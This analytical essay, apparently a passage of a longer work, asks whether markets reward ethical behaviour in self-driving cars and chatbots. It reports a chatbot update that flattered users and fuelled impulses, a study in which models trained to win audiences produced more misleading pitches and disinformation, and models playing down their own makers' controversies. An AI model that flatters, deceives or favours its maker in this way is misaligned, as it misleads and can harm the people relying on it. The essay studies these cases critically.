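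Sweden had asked for no speeding at all, so this is a compromise. It did help Tesla, as Finland, which had been among the doubters, approved the system that month (Karlsson, *Ett steg närmre självkörande Tesla i EU*, 2026). The committee has yet to vote on EU-wide approval. Its December meeting moved from the 1st to the 15th, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, wrote in its *Q&A* (2026) that a vote was possible then. If the committee rejects the system, the Danish authority expects the Dutch approval to lapse after six months, along with the national approvals based on it.

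The pressure came from governments, and buyers had little to do with any of this. The pressure worked because Tesla wanted to sell to the whole continent. Each government could represent its pedestrians as well as its motorists.

Even a numerical setting is an unreliable guide to how the car will behave. A Belgian road-safety group tested Tesla's system and found that it frequently exceeded speed limits and tried to overtake cyclists on streets where overtaking them is illegal, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). No setting covers illegal overtaking of cyclists, so an owner could learn about it only from experience or from someone else's test.

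### Buying a ride

Robotaxi passengers have no such menu. They choose a destination, and the operator decides how the car drives. Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, provides more than half a million robotaxi rides a week. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

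That total combines passengers and bystanders, so it doesn't show which group became safer. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, an earlier study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them at Waymo, gives separate figures for pedestrians and cyclists. In 56.7 million miles of driving, crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% rarer than with human drivers, and crashes that injured cyclists were 82% rarer. Waymo's passengers were evidently not becoming safer at the expense of people on foot. But a car that watches every direction at once and never drives drunk will hurt fewer people under almost any ethical setting. The record shows how well the cars drive, but not how much weight Waymo's planner gives its passengers.

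Half a million rides a week do not show whether passengers reward this safety towards bystanders, because passengers could equally be choosing the cars for privacy, novelty or smooth braking. A test would need two services with similar prices and waiting times but different rates of injuring pedestrians, and passengers who knew the difference. A rider may notice that a car gives way at crossings, but may also find the waiting tiresome.

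The clearest penalties have come from government. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then suspended driverless freeway trips across the country. Passengers lost a faster route, and the restrictions most obviously protected road workers and police officers, who were not Waymo's customers.

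A harsher case involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month and accused it of withholding footage of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Because the state acted so soon, the case doesn't show whether riders would have stopped using Cruise on their own.

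Operators have strong reasons to protect bystanders even if passengers don't care, because they need permits and have no human driver to blame after a crash. Someone who chose Waymo over a human-driven taxi might be pleased by its record with pedestrians, but permits and liability could have produced the same record without any pressure from customers.

### A weight that nobody can read

In the planner described at the start, the weight w on the occupant's risk was a number in the code that an engineer could read. Many newer planners, including Tesla's, are neural networks that turn camera images into a path and are trained largely on recordings of human driving. How much room the network has learned to leave a cyclist is stored somewhere among its millions of internal numbers, and no single one can be labelled w. If the recorded drivers pass close to cyclists, the car may do so too, without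 anyone having decided that it should.

Owners can't learn much about dilemmas from experience either. Suppose that once every 100 million miles, a car meets a situation in which its ethical setting determines who gets seriously hurt. For comparison, the United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles. An owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet such a situation about once every 8,300 years. A fleet of a million cars driven that much would meet about 120 a year, so the maker could learn from its fleet what an individual owner almost certainly could not.

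Even large mileage totals can be weak evidence about such rare events. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports that nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres (about 15 million miles) with the system "without any relevant incidents". At a rate of one critical situation per 100 million miles, there was an 86% chance that the cars would meet none in that distance, however well or badly they would have handled one. At the same rate, Waymo's 270 million miles would include two or three such situations.

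Everyday driving gives owners far more chances to observe how the car behaves, since it may pass several cyclists on one trip. But a passenger can hardly judge from the back seat whether the gap was 1.2 metres or 1.5, and nearly all close passes end harmlessly. The cyclist notices the difference much more, but did not buy the car and so has no buying decision to reconsider.

### The market for lemons

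In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used the example of second-hand cars to explain what can happen when sellers know a product's quality and buyers don't. Suppose the cars are worth between $0 and $20,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car ought to be sold, but because buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, all cars have the same price.

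At a price of $10,000, only owners who value their car at less than that will sell. The cars on offer are worth $5,000 on average to their owners and $7,500 to buyers, so nobody should pay $10,000. If the price drops to $8,000, the owners of the best cars withdraw them, and the average car left is worth only $6,000 to buyers. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to buyers than they would have to pay, so no cars are sold, although each sale would have benefited both sides.

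Harm-minimising cars could disappear in a similar way. In the British pricing survey, the average respondent would pay extra for a car that saves the greater number. Such a car might have to drive more slowly and brake more often. A rival maker could claim to offer the same thing and charge the same premium, but build a car that drove faster and braked less. Since buyers couldn't tell the two apart, they would have no reason to pay the premium for either. Makers would instead compete on what buyers can notice in a test drive, such as speed, comfort and confident lane changes, some of which put people outside the car at greater risk.

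The comparison with used cars has a limit. Owners of good used cars withdraw them from Akerlof's market because they would lose money by selling and can keep the cars instead. But a harm-minimising weight costs almost nothing to install, so a maker might use one out of conscience or legal caution even if no customer paid for it.

Makers are also less likely to compete to raise w when settings are hidden, because a firm that raised it secretly would gain no customers. The market then neither rewards consideration nor eliminates it, and w depends on engineers' habits, liability and regulation. Makers could still start competing to raise w if buyers got partial information, such as a badge for passenger protection alone.

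Guarantees and brand names, two market remedies Akerlof noted for hidden quality, do not fit this case well. A guarantee normally compensates the buyer when the product fails, but the person harmed by a protective car is likely to be someone else. A brand earns trust when customers find out what they bought and decide whether to buy again, but they cannot learn this way from an event that comes once in 8,300 years.

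### Making the setting visible

Independent testers could check cars' ethical settings on buyers' behalf. They already examine how vehicles affect people outside them. Euro NCAP, which runs Europe's best-known consumer crash tests, found in November 2026 that three in seven city delivery trucks fell short on protecting pedestrians and cyclists, as ETSC reported. To test ethical settings, testers could send a car past a dummy cyclist many times, with an oncoming lorry on the other side, and measure the gap it leaves. They would not have to wait for rare events, because the test measures everyday driving. They would need to score passenger and bystander safety separately, because otherwise a car could earn a high mark by making only its passengers safer.

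A maker could also train a car to behave well on the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. A rating would also apply only to the software version tested, which the maker could replace the following week.

Published crash data are harder to manipulate, but they accumulate slowly. Suppose bystanders are badly hurt in critical situations once per 100 million miles in one fleet and twice in another. A standard statistical test would need about 68 such injuries in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so each fleet would have to drive roughly 2.3 billion miles. That is over eight times the distance in Waymo's analysis, though about 190,000 privately owned cars would cover it in a year. Minor injuries are more common, so comparing them would take less time. Either comparison would still have to account for where the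 cars drive, since a fleet in a city centre meets more pedestrians than one on motorways.

An audit that gives experts access to the software could reveal the most. A neural network has no readable w, but auditors can infer one from the car's choices in a simulator. This applies the method of revealed preference to the car instead of its buyer. In the earlier example, a car that takes manoeuvre A, the safer one for its occupant, must be using a weight above 1.5. If the car switches to B when B's risk to the occupant falls from 4% to 3%, its weight must be below 3. Thousands of such pairs would narrow the range, or show that the car has no consistent weight and treats cyclists differently at night or in rain.

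RDW, for example, spent more than 18 months auditing Tesla's driver-assistance system. It did over 3,000 hours of testing and more than 1,000 test runs, and checked Tesla's own data and statistics. It now requires monthly safety reports instead of the usual yearly ones. RDW published its conclusion that the system is at least as safe as other driver-assistance systems, without separate figures for people inside and outside the car.

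Outsiders can't easily check that conclusion. RDW says it cannot always release details because manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information, and according to Popa, Tesla asked for the safety file to stay confidential. Six days after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council wrote to RDW questioning its claim that the system benefits road safety when drivers use it correctly (*Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026). A confidential audit can still keep a dangerous car off the road, but a buyer comparing two approved cars learns only that both passed.

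Names can mislead buyers too. Hölzer says people often assume that a car able to drive itself in one environment can do so everywhere, and that marketing encourages this mistake. After a serious accident, the Chinese government told carmakers to stop using "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance. Germany's demand that Tesla rename its system had a similar purpose. Rules like these can keep buyers from being misled about who is driving, but they don't tell buyers whom the car protects.

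A label showing w next to the price could have the same bad effect as a crash rating that counted weight, because makers could then compete to sell protection at other people's expense. A public audit combined with a maximum w would limit that competition, but then the state, rather than the market, would have settled the most important part of the question.

### When there are only a few to choose from

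Even if buyers had all this information, they could choose only from what makers offered. Training a planner takes huge amounts of driving data and computing power, so only a few firms may be able to do it, and several car brands can license the same software from one supplier. A buyer who wanted a w of 1 couldn't get it if the only cars on sale had values of 1.3, 1.4 and 2.

The setting is also bundled with everything else the customer is buying. A passenger who prefers the more considerate of two robotaxi companies may still take the other company's car on a wet evening if it is ten minutes closer, and that company would see one more satisfied customer. With twenty companies, a considerate one might well be nearby, but a fleet is cheaper to run when it has enough cars in an area to reach passengers quickly, which favours a few large companies in each city.

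Concentration makes oversight easier, since a regulator can examine three planners much more thoroughly than thirty. It also makes errors more uniform. Human drivers make different mistakes, whereas several Waymo cars entered a closed construction site because they share the same software. Every car in the fleet would apply a wrong weight until the company corrected it.

More competitors would do little for pedestrians. A passenger who distrusts one robotaxi company can book with another, but a pedestrian crossing the street still encounters both companies' cars.

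## Have markets for chatbots rewarded the conduct people say they want?

Chatbots are an easier test than cars of whether buyers can shape a machine's conduct. A chatbot answers questions using a language model, software trained on huge amounts of text. Someone who dislikes one chatbot can try a rival within minutes, often for free. Daily users also see far more of how a chatbot behaves than car owners see of how their car behaves around cyclists. The stakes can be as high as on the road, because some people turn to chatbots in a crisis.

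Competition is still limited. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese app DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in early 2026, according to the *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) by Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use.

A car's ethical setting divides risk between different people, whereas a chatbot's maker more often has to choose between pleasing users now and benefiting those same users later.

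### The flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Four days later it started to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

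During training, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

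Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid answer scores 8 for quality and 6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If quality has a weight of 1 and approval a weight of u, the totals are 8 + 6u and 5 + 9u, so the flattering answer wins when u is greater than 1. The designers could produce a chatbot that flatters users without having decided to, just as a car's planner can favour its occupants because of a weight that nobody examined.

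The new version of GPT‑4o had generally done well in OpenAI's standard tests. Users had also liked it in an A/B test, which gives a small number of people the new version and compares their ratings and usage with other people's. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, though OpenAI had not specifically asked them to check for sycophancy. OpenAI released it because users had liked it, a decision the company later described as "the wrong call". *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

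The episode shows that users can initially approve of conduct that the maker rejects on reflection. It is weaker evidence that users changed their minds. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports later complaints that the model was obsequious, but these may not have come from the people who liked the update in the test. A thumbs-up also applies to a single answer, whereas flattery becomes easier to recognise over many conversations. OpenAI acted within days, in response to early usage and internal signals rather than lost sales.

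A/B tests are also bad at finding rare harms. Suppose flattery seriously harms one user in 10,000. A test on 10,000 people would have a 37% chance of including nobody it harms. But ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users that August, according to VentureBeat, so about 70,000 of them would be at risk. The other 9,999 in every 10,000 might prefer the flattering answers. OpenAI now says it will block a release over problems like sycophancy even when A/B tests look good. Later in 2025 it said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

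### The campaign to bring GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users complained that this had disrupted their work, while others missed the model for more personal reasons. Platformer's newsletter *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within 24 hours. Willison (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, as saying that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it".

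These users were not asking for the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier. Many missed GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, and a warm answer can still be candid. But OpenAI also said GPT-5 was less sycophantic, so some users may have missed being agreed with, and the complaints don't distinguish that from missing the warmth.

A considered judgment is one that a person reaches with time to think and knowledge of the relevant facts. Many of GPT-4o's defenders had used it for months and gave reasons for wanting it back, so their view was more considered than a quick thumbs-up. It is less clear whether they knew the relevant facts. According to Futurism, Altman wrote that some people who used ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach benefited, but that others were being "unknowingly nudged away from their longer term well-being". Users who don't notice such a nudge can't take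 it into account, however long they think. But Altman's remark doesn't show that any particular user was wrong about what had helped them.

A user's mistaken judgment can last for weeks. VentureBeat describes the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who spent 300 hours over 21 days in conversations with ChatGPT that convinced him he had discovered a world-changing mathematical theory. He would presumably have given it high ratings throughout. He stopped believing in the theory when he asked Google's Gemini, which put the chance that he was right at "approaching 0%". A rival product helped Brooks by giving him a second opinion, but it can only help users this way if they think to ask.

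OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that the earlier complaints had led it to add controls for warmth and enthusiasm to newer models (OpenAI, 2026). Users protested again, partly because they found the replacement cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The 0.1% figure may understate demand, because OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying users. By the end of that month ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and 50 million subscribers, according to 9to5Mac. If the 0.1% refers to all users, it could mean as many as 900,000 people, or nearly 2% of subscribers. These users could easily switch to another chatbot, but no other company could sell them GPT-4o.

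### Training models to win customers

The April update mixed user approval with many other signals. El and Zou (2025) isolated the effect of approval in *Moloch's Bargain* by training two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions. Another language model then played 20 people with different biographies, each of whom gave their thoughts on both versions and chose one.

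El and Zou trained the models in two ways. The first taught a model to imitate the versions that most of the audience preferred. The second also taught it to predict the audience's comments. They then tested the models on 1,024 new items per task and had a further language model check the messages for problems such as false claims, even though the instructions had told the models to be truthful. The second method gave these results:

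| Model and task | Share of contests won against its untrained version | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
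| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The campaign statements also contained more populist language, and more of the social media posts encouraged unsafe behaviour. El and Zou conclude that competing for an audience "consistently erodes alignment", meaning it makes models less truthful and less safe.

That is too strong. The clearest case is Qwen on social media, where false posts rose from about 17 to 49 in 1,024. But Llama's misleading sales pitches rose only from about 23 to 27, and its social media posts became more popular and more accurate at the same time. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading while winning almost no extra customers, so its audience can hardly have been rewarding the deception. (The paper's abstract makes the pattern look neater by sometimes pairing a gain from one model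 or training method with a harm from another.)

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. Misleading pitches and populism again increased on average, by 18% and 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The effect therefore depends on the audience, or at least on how the researchers describe it.

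El and Zou also tested some of the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This is close to the simulated result, so the simulated buyers predicted first impressions well. But nobody in the test had to use a product after choosing a pitch. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description mentioned no material. A customer who received a hard plastic case could return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that real users might punish fabrications in ways that their simulated ones could not.

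Customers can't as easily apply that check to a false post or campaign statement, because readers may never learn that it was false and the harm may fall on other people. Some protection came from a supplier instead. OpenAI's system blocked El and Zou when they tried to train one of its models on the election task, but they found no comparable restrictions on sales or social media.

### Leaving ChatGPT over a military contract

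In early 2026 some chatbot users acted on behalf of other people. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had refused to let the US government use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract on 27 February. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI replaced it in a deal worth up to $200 million, and that some users called for a boycott.

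Two Sensor Tower analysts measured the response, Lee (2026) in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* and Huang (2026) in *State of AI 2026*. The research group Epoch AI also surveyed representative samples of American adults about which chatbots they had used in the past week.

| Measure in the United States | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People deleting the ChatGPT app, 28 February | Up 295% on the previous day | Lee |
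| People deleting it, 9–15 March (the peak week) | About 200% above average | Huang |
| ChatGPT's daily users, around 1 March | Down 2% on the previous week | Lee |
| Claude ahead of ChatGPT in daily downloads | 1–5 March | Huang |
| Adults using Claude each week, early March to early April | From 3.0% to 4.3% | Epoch AI |

The 295% rise in deletions looks dramatic because few people delete the app on a normal day. If one user in 1,000 usually does, the rise brings that to about four. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription. The campaign group QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million supporters, but FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that this included people who had only pledged to stop or posted about the boycott. Even 2.5 million would be less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

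Claude's gains lasted longer than the burst of deletions. ChatGPT regained its lead in daily downloads after 5 March, but by June the gap was still much narrower than before. Card payments by about 28 million Americans indicate that the number of paying Claude customers grew by roughly 75% between January and mid-May, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026).

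The boycott doesn't explain all of this. Claude had entered the App Store's top ten on 13 February, after a Super Bowl advertising campaign, and EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* also credits new products. In early February, *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) had already described ChatGPT's loss of market share. Epoch AI says that its survey can't link Claude's rise to any event, and each wave included only about 50 to 90 Claude users. The dispute also gave Claude a lot of free publicity. ChatGPT kept growing and reached a billion monthly users in May.

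Some people evidently left for moral reasons, and their influence may have been out of proportion to their numbers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that OpenAI said on 3 March it was renegotiating its "rushed" agreement to add a ban on domestic surveillance of Americans. The timing fits a response to customers, but OpenAI was also facing public criticism, and the effects of customer losses and criticism are hard to separate.

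This was an easy case for moral shopping. One company had publicly refused something and another had signed a contract, so users didn't have to work out a hidden weight in software. Switching chatbots also required little sacrifice, so their choice doesn't show how much they would have given up to act on their principles.

Users may also ask a chatbot whether to keep using it. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a preregistered study, tested how models discuss controversies about AI companies. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek tended to play down their own makers' controversies compared with those of other companies, but the study found no such evidence for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. In one example, a user asked how to respond to a news story about OpenAI, and the model's advice began "Do not boycott".

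### When the user bears the harm

A car that puts its occupants' safety first passes risk to others, so even a well-informed buyer may want one. When a chatbot's flattering advice does harm, the person who follows it is usually the one harmed. Economists call this an internality, a harm that people do to themselves because they overlook it or give it too little weight. Markets should correct an internality more easily than a harm to others, since the customer has a reason to leave.

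One obstacle is that the quality of a chatbot's advice, like a car's ethical setting, is hard to observe even after long use. The person who put their savings into the restaurant never sees the candid answer they could have had, and if the restaurant fails, they may blame the location or the economy.

The other obstacle is self-control. Suppose a flattering answer gives a user a benefit of 3 now but a harm of 4 later, while a candid answer gives a benefit of 1 now and no later harm. Let b be the weight the user gives to later effects compared with immediate ones. During the conversation, the flattering answer is worth 3 − 4b to the user, which is more than the candid answer's 1 whenever b is less than a half. But if the user chooses a week in advance, all the benefits and harms lie in the future, so b applies to all of them. The flattering answer is then worth −b and the candid one b, so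 the same user chooses the candid one.

Makers could therefore get opposite answers from the same customers depending on when they ask. Thumbs-up ratings record what people want during a conversation, while a setting chosen beforehand comes closer to their considered judgment. OpenAI's controls for warmth and enthusiasm give users some of this choice, although they adjust the chatbot's tone and not necessarily its honesty. Choosing in advance works less well for someone who first opens a chatbot during a crisis, because that person will probably get the maker's default settings.

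Other people's ratings may have shaped that default. Since one model serves millions of users, contented people who reward agreeable answers can make the model more agreeable to someone who is delusional. Their ratings then create a negative externality by harming another customer.

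## Does what people pay for express what they think is right?

Some defenders of markets regard purchases as the best evidence of what people value, including their moral values, because a purchase costs money, while rating a chatbot's answer or replying to a survey is free. If they are right, car sales could show how people think motorists and bystanders ought to share risk, as well as what buyers want for themselves.

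### What purchases have in their favour

People may say that hens should live outdoors without meaning it. Paying an extra £1 a week for free-range eggs, which adds up to more than £500 over ten years, is a sign of commitment, unless the buyer prefers the taste.

Purchases also reflect knowledge that no official has. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), using tin as an example. If a source of tin is lost, the price rises, and firms all over the world use less tin without having to know why. Similarly, no regulator knows how much every parent, courier and nervous passenger would pay for a gentler or faster car, but their purchases could show it.

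A market can also serve people who disagree. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman compared it to a vote in which each person gets the colour of tie they voted for, while in an ordinary election the minority has to accept the majority's choice. People who disagree about w, the weight given to an occupant's risk, could likewise buy different cars without having to persuade each other first.

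### When the risk falls on someone else

These arguments work well for eggs and ties, but less well for choices that put other people in danger.

A costly purchase is better evidence of a buyer's moral views when it benefits other people. A buyer who pays £1,000 more for a car that puts its occupants at some risk to spare pedestrians probably cares about pedestrians, since a selfish buyer would not pay extra for that. A buyer who pays £1,000 more for a car that protects its occupants evidently cares about their own safety, but they may think it wrong to shift the risk onto strangers and buy the car anyway. Or, like many buyers of large SUVs, they may never have thought about it.

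Hayek's argument has a similar gap. People with a use for tin can bid for it, so what they know affects the price. A cyclist may know which junctions are frightening and when a car is too close, but the cyclist isn't buying the car, so carmakers can ignore that knowledge without losing a sale. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek conceded that society needs some substitute for prices in similar cases, such as factory smoke and noise, which harm people other than the factory's owner.

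Variety in cars, unlike variety in ties, affects people other than the buyers. If one neighbour buys a car with a w of 1 and another buys a car with a w of 3, a cyclist on their street has to share the road with both, however strongly the cyclist prefers considerate cars.

### The consumer and the citizen

The philosopher Sagoff (1981) argued in *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* that shopping and moral judgement are different activities. As consumers, people seek what they want for themselves, and as citizens they seek what they think is right for the community. Sagoff admits to speeding on the highway while wanting the police to enforce the speed limit, and to buying drinks in throwaway bottles while urging a state senator to ban such bottles. The people who told Bonnefon and colleagues that they approved of harm-minimising cars but would rather buy cars that protect their passengers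 seem to fit this description.

But speeding can be explained without two sets of values. In the earlier invented case, each owner was safer in a protective car, yet all were worse off when everyone bought one. A completely selfish owner would therefore buy a protective car and vote to ban them, because the purchase changes one car and the vote might change them all. So voting against what one buys does not prove that the vote was a moral judgement. Another of Sagoff's examples is harder to explain by self-interest. He supports the law that protects endangered species despite having "no earthly use" for the Colorado squawfish, a rare river fish. A motorist who never walks or cycles but still votes for considerate cars would be a similar case.

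Sagoff's more important claim is that judging something to be right is different from wanting it. Unlike a want, a moral judgement can be mistaken, and other people can ask for the reasons behind it. Sagoff writes that no amount of money will make three the square root of six, and people's willingness to pay for racial segregation does not make segregation any better. Markets are a good way to decide how many yo-yos and frisbees to make because that question has no correct answer.

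Governments sometimes refuse to let willingness to pay decide questions of safety. In 1970 the US Congress told the Labor Department to protect workers from toxic substances as far as feasible. Textile companies argued that limits on cotton dust would cost more than they were worth. But in 1981 the Supreme Court ruled five to three that rules made under this law did not have to pass a cost-benefit test.

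Many economists reply that moral concern is just one more preference. If a buyer would pay £50 to make strangers safer, economists can count that £50 alongside what the buyer would pay for comfort or speed. Similarly, in the models of car buyers described earlier, a stranger's life has a fraction of the weight of the buyer's own.

Willingness to pay is a useful measure of how strongly people hold a view, but it cannot show whether the view is correct. Sagoff quotes two economists who argued that opponents of abortion could end it completely if they felt strongly enough to outbid everyone who wanted one. Such an auction would measure feeling and wealth, but the two sides disagree about whether abortion is wrong. Sagoff also points out that economists give reasons for their own belief that policy should be efficient, and expect other people to listen, rather than offering to pay for it.

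According to Resources' *Environmental economics not dead but thriving*, the economist Kopp sees economists' rejection of paternalism as the real source of disagreement with philosophers. He thinks the two groups could agree on what makes a life go well, but not on how much weight each part should have. Economists want to let each person decide that for their own life. This is a good reason to let a buyer choose legroom over a better stereo, but a poor reason to let the buyer choose w, because a limit on w protects the cyclist and makes no claim about what is good for the motorist.

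A better reply to Sagoff is that voters are not always thoughtful either. In *Citizen or Consumer?*, Munger asks readers to separate how citizens and consumers actually choose from how they ideally should. It would be unfair to compare a selfish shopper with an imaginary voter who studies every issue. Voting, like answering a survey, can also cost people almost nothing. Suppose a rule requiring considerate cars would cost a motorist £500, and the chance that their vote decides the matter is one in a million. Voting for the rule then costs them 0.05p on average, so the vote shows little about how much they would sacrifice. Voters are at least choosing what everyone should have to do, though, while car buyers are choosing only their own car.

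### Safety as something to buy

Other philosophers object to treating certain goods as merchandise. Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in several ways. They use tools, admire paintings, love their friends and respect strangers. In her view, markets suit things that people value for their use, and paying for something else can mean valuing it in the wrong way. Anderson also doubts that the extra pay for dangerous jobs reveals what workers think their lives are worth, because many take these jobs to support their families.

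In Anderson's account of markets, customers do not have to justify what they want, and when they are unhappy they usually leave (which economists call "exit") instead of arguing ("voice"). Unlike a robotaxi passenger, who can do both, a pedestrian can only argue.

It is less clear that putting a number on the cyclist's safety is disrespectful in itself, since a car without such a number still has to pass at some distance. Anderson's argument is therefore little help in choosing w, but it is a reason to make whoever chooses it answerable to cyclists as well as customers.

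Michael Sandel makes two objections in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012). The first is about fairness, because a sale may not be truly voluntary if one side is desperate. For example, a robotaxi company might pay residents of a poor district to accept a riskier setting on their streets, and they might agree because they need the money. The second is that buying and selling can corrupt a good by changing how people think about it. Sandel discusses a study of Israeli nurseries that began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late collections went up, apparently because parents now saw lateness as a service they had paid for, and they stayed high after the nurseries dropped the fine.

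Equal incomes would largely remove the objection from fairness, but not the objection from corruption. An owner who had paid extra for a protective car might come to regard the added risk to cyclists as something they had bought and were entitled to. A study of nurseries can't confirm this prediction about how car owners would think.

Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski defend markets against both Anderson and Sandel in *Markets without Limits* (2016). Their central principle is that if people may do something for free, they may do it for money. They also argue that what a payment means depends on culture, and that a society should change its customs if a taboo on payment does real damage. They think the ban on selling kidneys does such damage. Their argument is a strong answer to the idea that putting a price on something is insulting in itself.

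Brennan and Jaworski's argument gives much less support to a market in protective cars. They accept that paying for a wrongful act, such as murder, does not make it permissible. Whether a carmaker may sell protection that shifts risk onto a cyclist therefore depends on whether the owner may impose that risk, which the sale does not determine.

### People with less to spend

Suppose two people care equally about strangers, and each would give up 0.1% of a year's income to make their car less dangerous to strangers. The one who earns £20,000 would pay £20, and the one who earns £200,000 would pay £200. It would take ten of the lower earners to offer as much as one of the higher earners. If a carmaker charges £100 extra for the safer version, only the higher earner will buy it, and the carmaker may conclude that richer people care more about strangers.

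An economist advising a government can correct for this by giving more weight to a pound from a poorer person. If the weights are inversely proportional to income, the £20 and the £200 count equally. A carmaker can't use such weights, because its revenue is the actual £20 or £200.

Bartling, Valero and Weber varied how much money consumers had in a laboratory market and found that higher income increased the share of socially responsible purchases. They conclude that economic growth could reduce some of the harm that consumption causes. The finding also implies that a poorer person who buys the cheaper, more harmful product may care about the harm just as much as someone who avoids that product.

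Car purchases don't reflect what bystanders want. A cyclist might be willing to pay £200 a year for cars to keep their distance, but no dealer sells that. If the cyclist spent the money on a car instead, carmakers would count the purchase as demand for protecting the people inside.

### Could strangers strike a deal?

Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people can sometimes settle harms like these between themselves. In his best-known example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land and eat the crops. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer can pay the rancher to keep fewer of them. If the law makes the rancher liable, the rancher must pay for the crops the cattle eat. When bargaining costs nothing, the two end up with the same number of cattle under either law, and the law determines only who pays.

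We can try the same reasoning on the car that has to choose between manoeuvres A and B. Compared with B, A lowers the occupant's risk of serious injury by two percentage points and raises the cyclist's by three. If each would pay £1,000 to avoid one percentage point of risk, the occupant would pay up to £2,000 for A and the cyclist up to £3,000 for B. If the occupant has the right to choose, the cyclist can offer £2,500 for B, and both are better off. If the cyclist has a right to B, the occupant can't offer enough for the cyclist to accept A. Either way, the car performs B, which does less harm.

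On a real road, the two strangers are near each other for a few seconds and cannot talk. The amounts at stake are also too small to negotiate over. Suppose a slightly closer pass adds 1 in 100 million to a cyclist's chance of dying, and the cyclist would pay 2p to avoid it. If a million cars each make a thousand such passes a year, the added risk will still kill about ten people in that time.

Phones and cars might one day make such payments automatically, which would remove the effort of negotiating. But car owners could earn money by threatening to pass closer than they wanted to, and a child without a phone could not pay. Differences in income would also affect the outcome. If the cyclist could afford only £100 per percentage point, they would offer £300 for B, the occupant would refuse, and the car would perform the more harmful manoeuvre.

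Coase knew that bargaining usually has costs, and he wanted people to compare the realistic alternatives, including regulation, case by case. In traffic, the costs of bargaining are so high that only other arrangements are realistic.

### Does trading weaken moral restraint?

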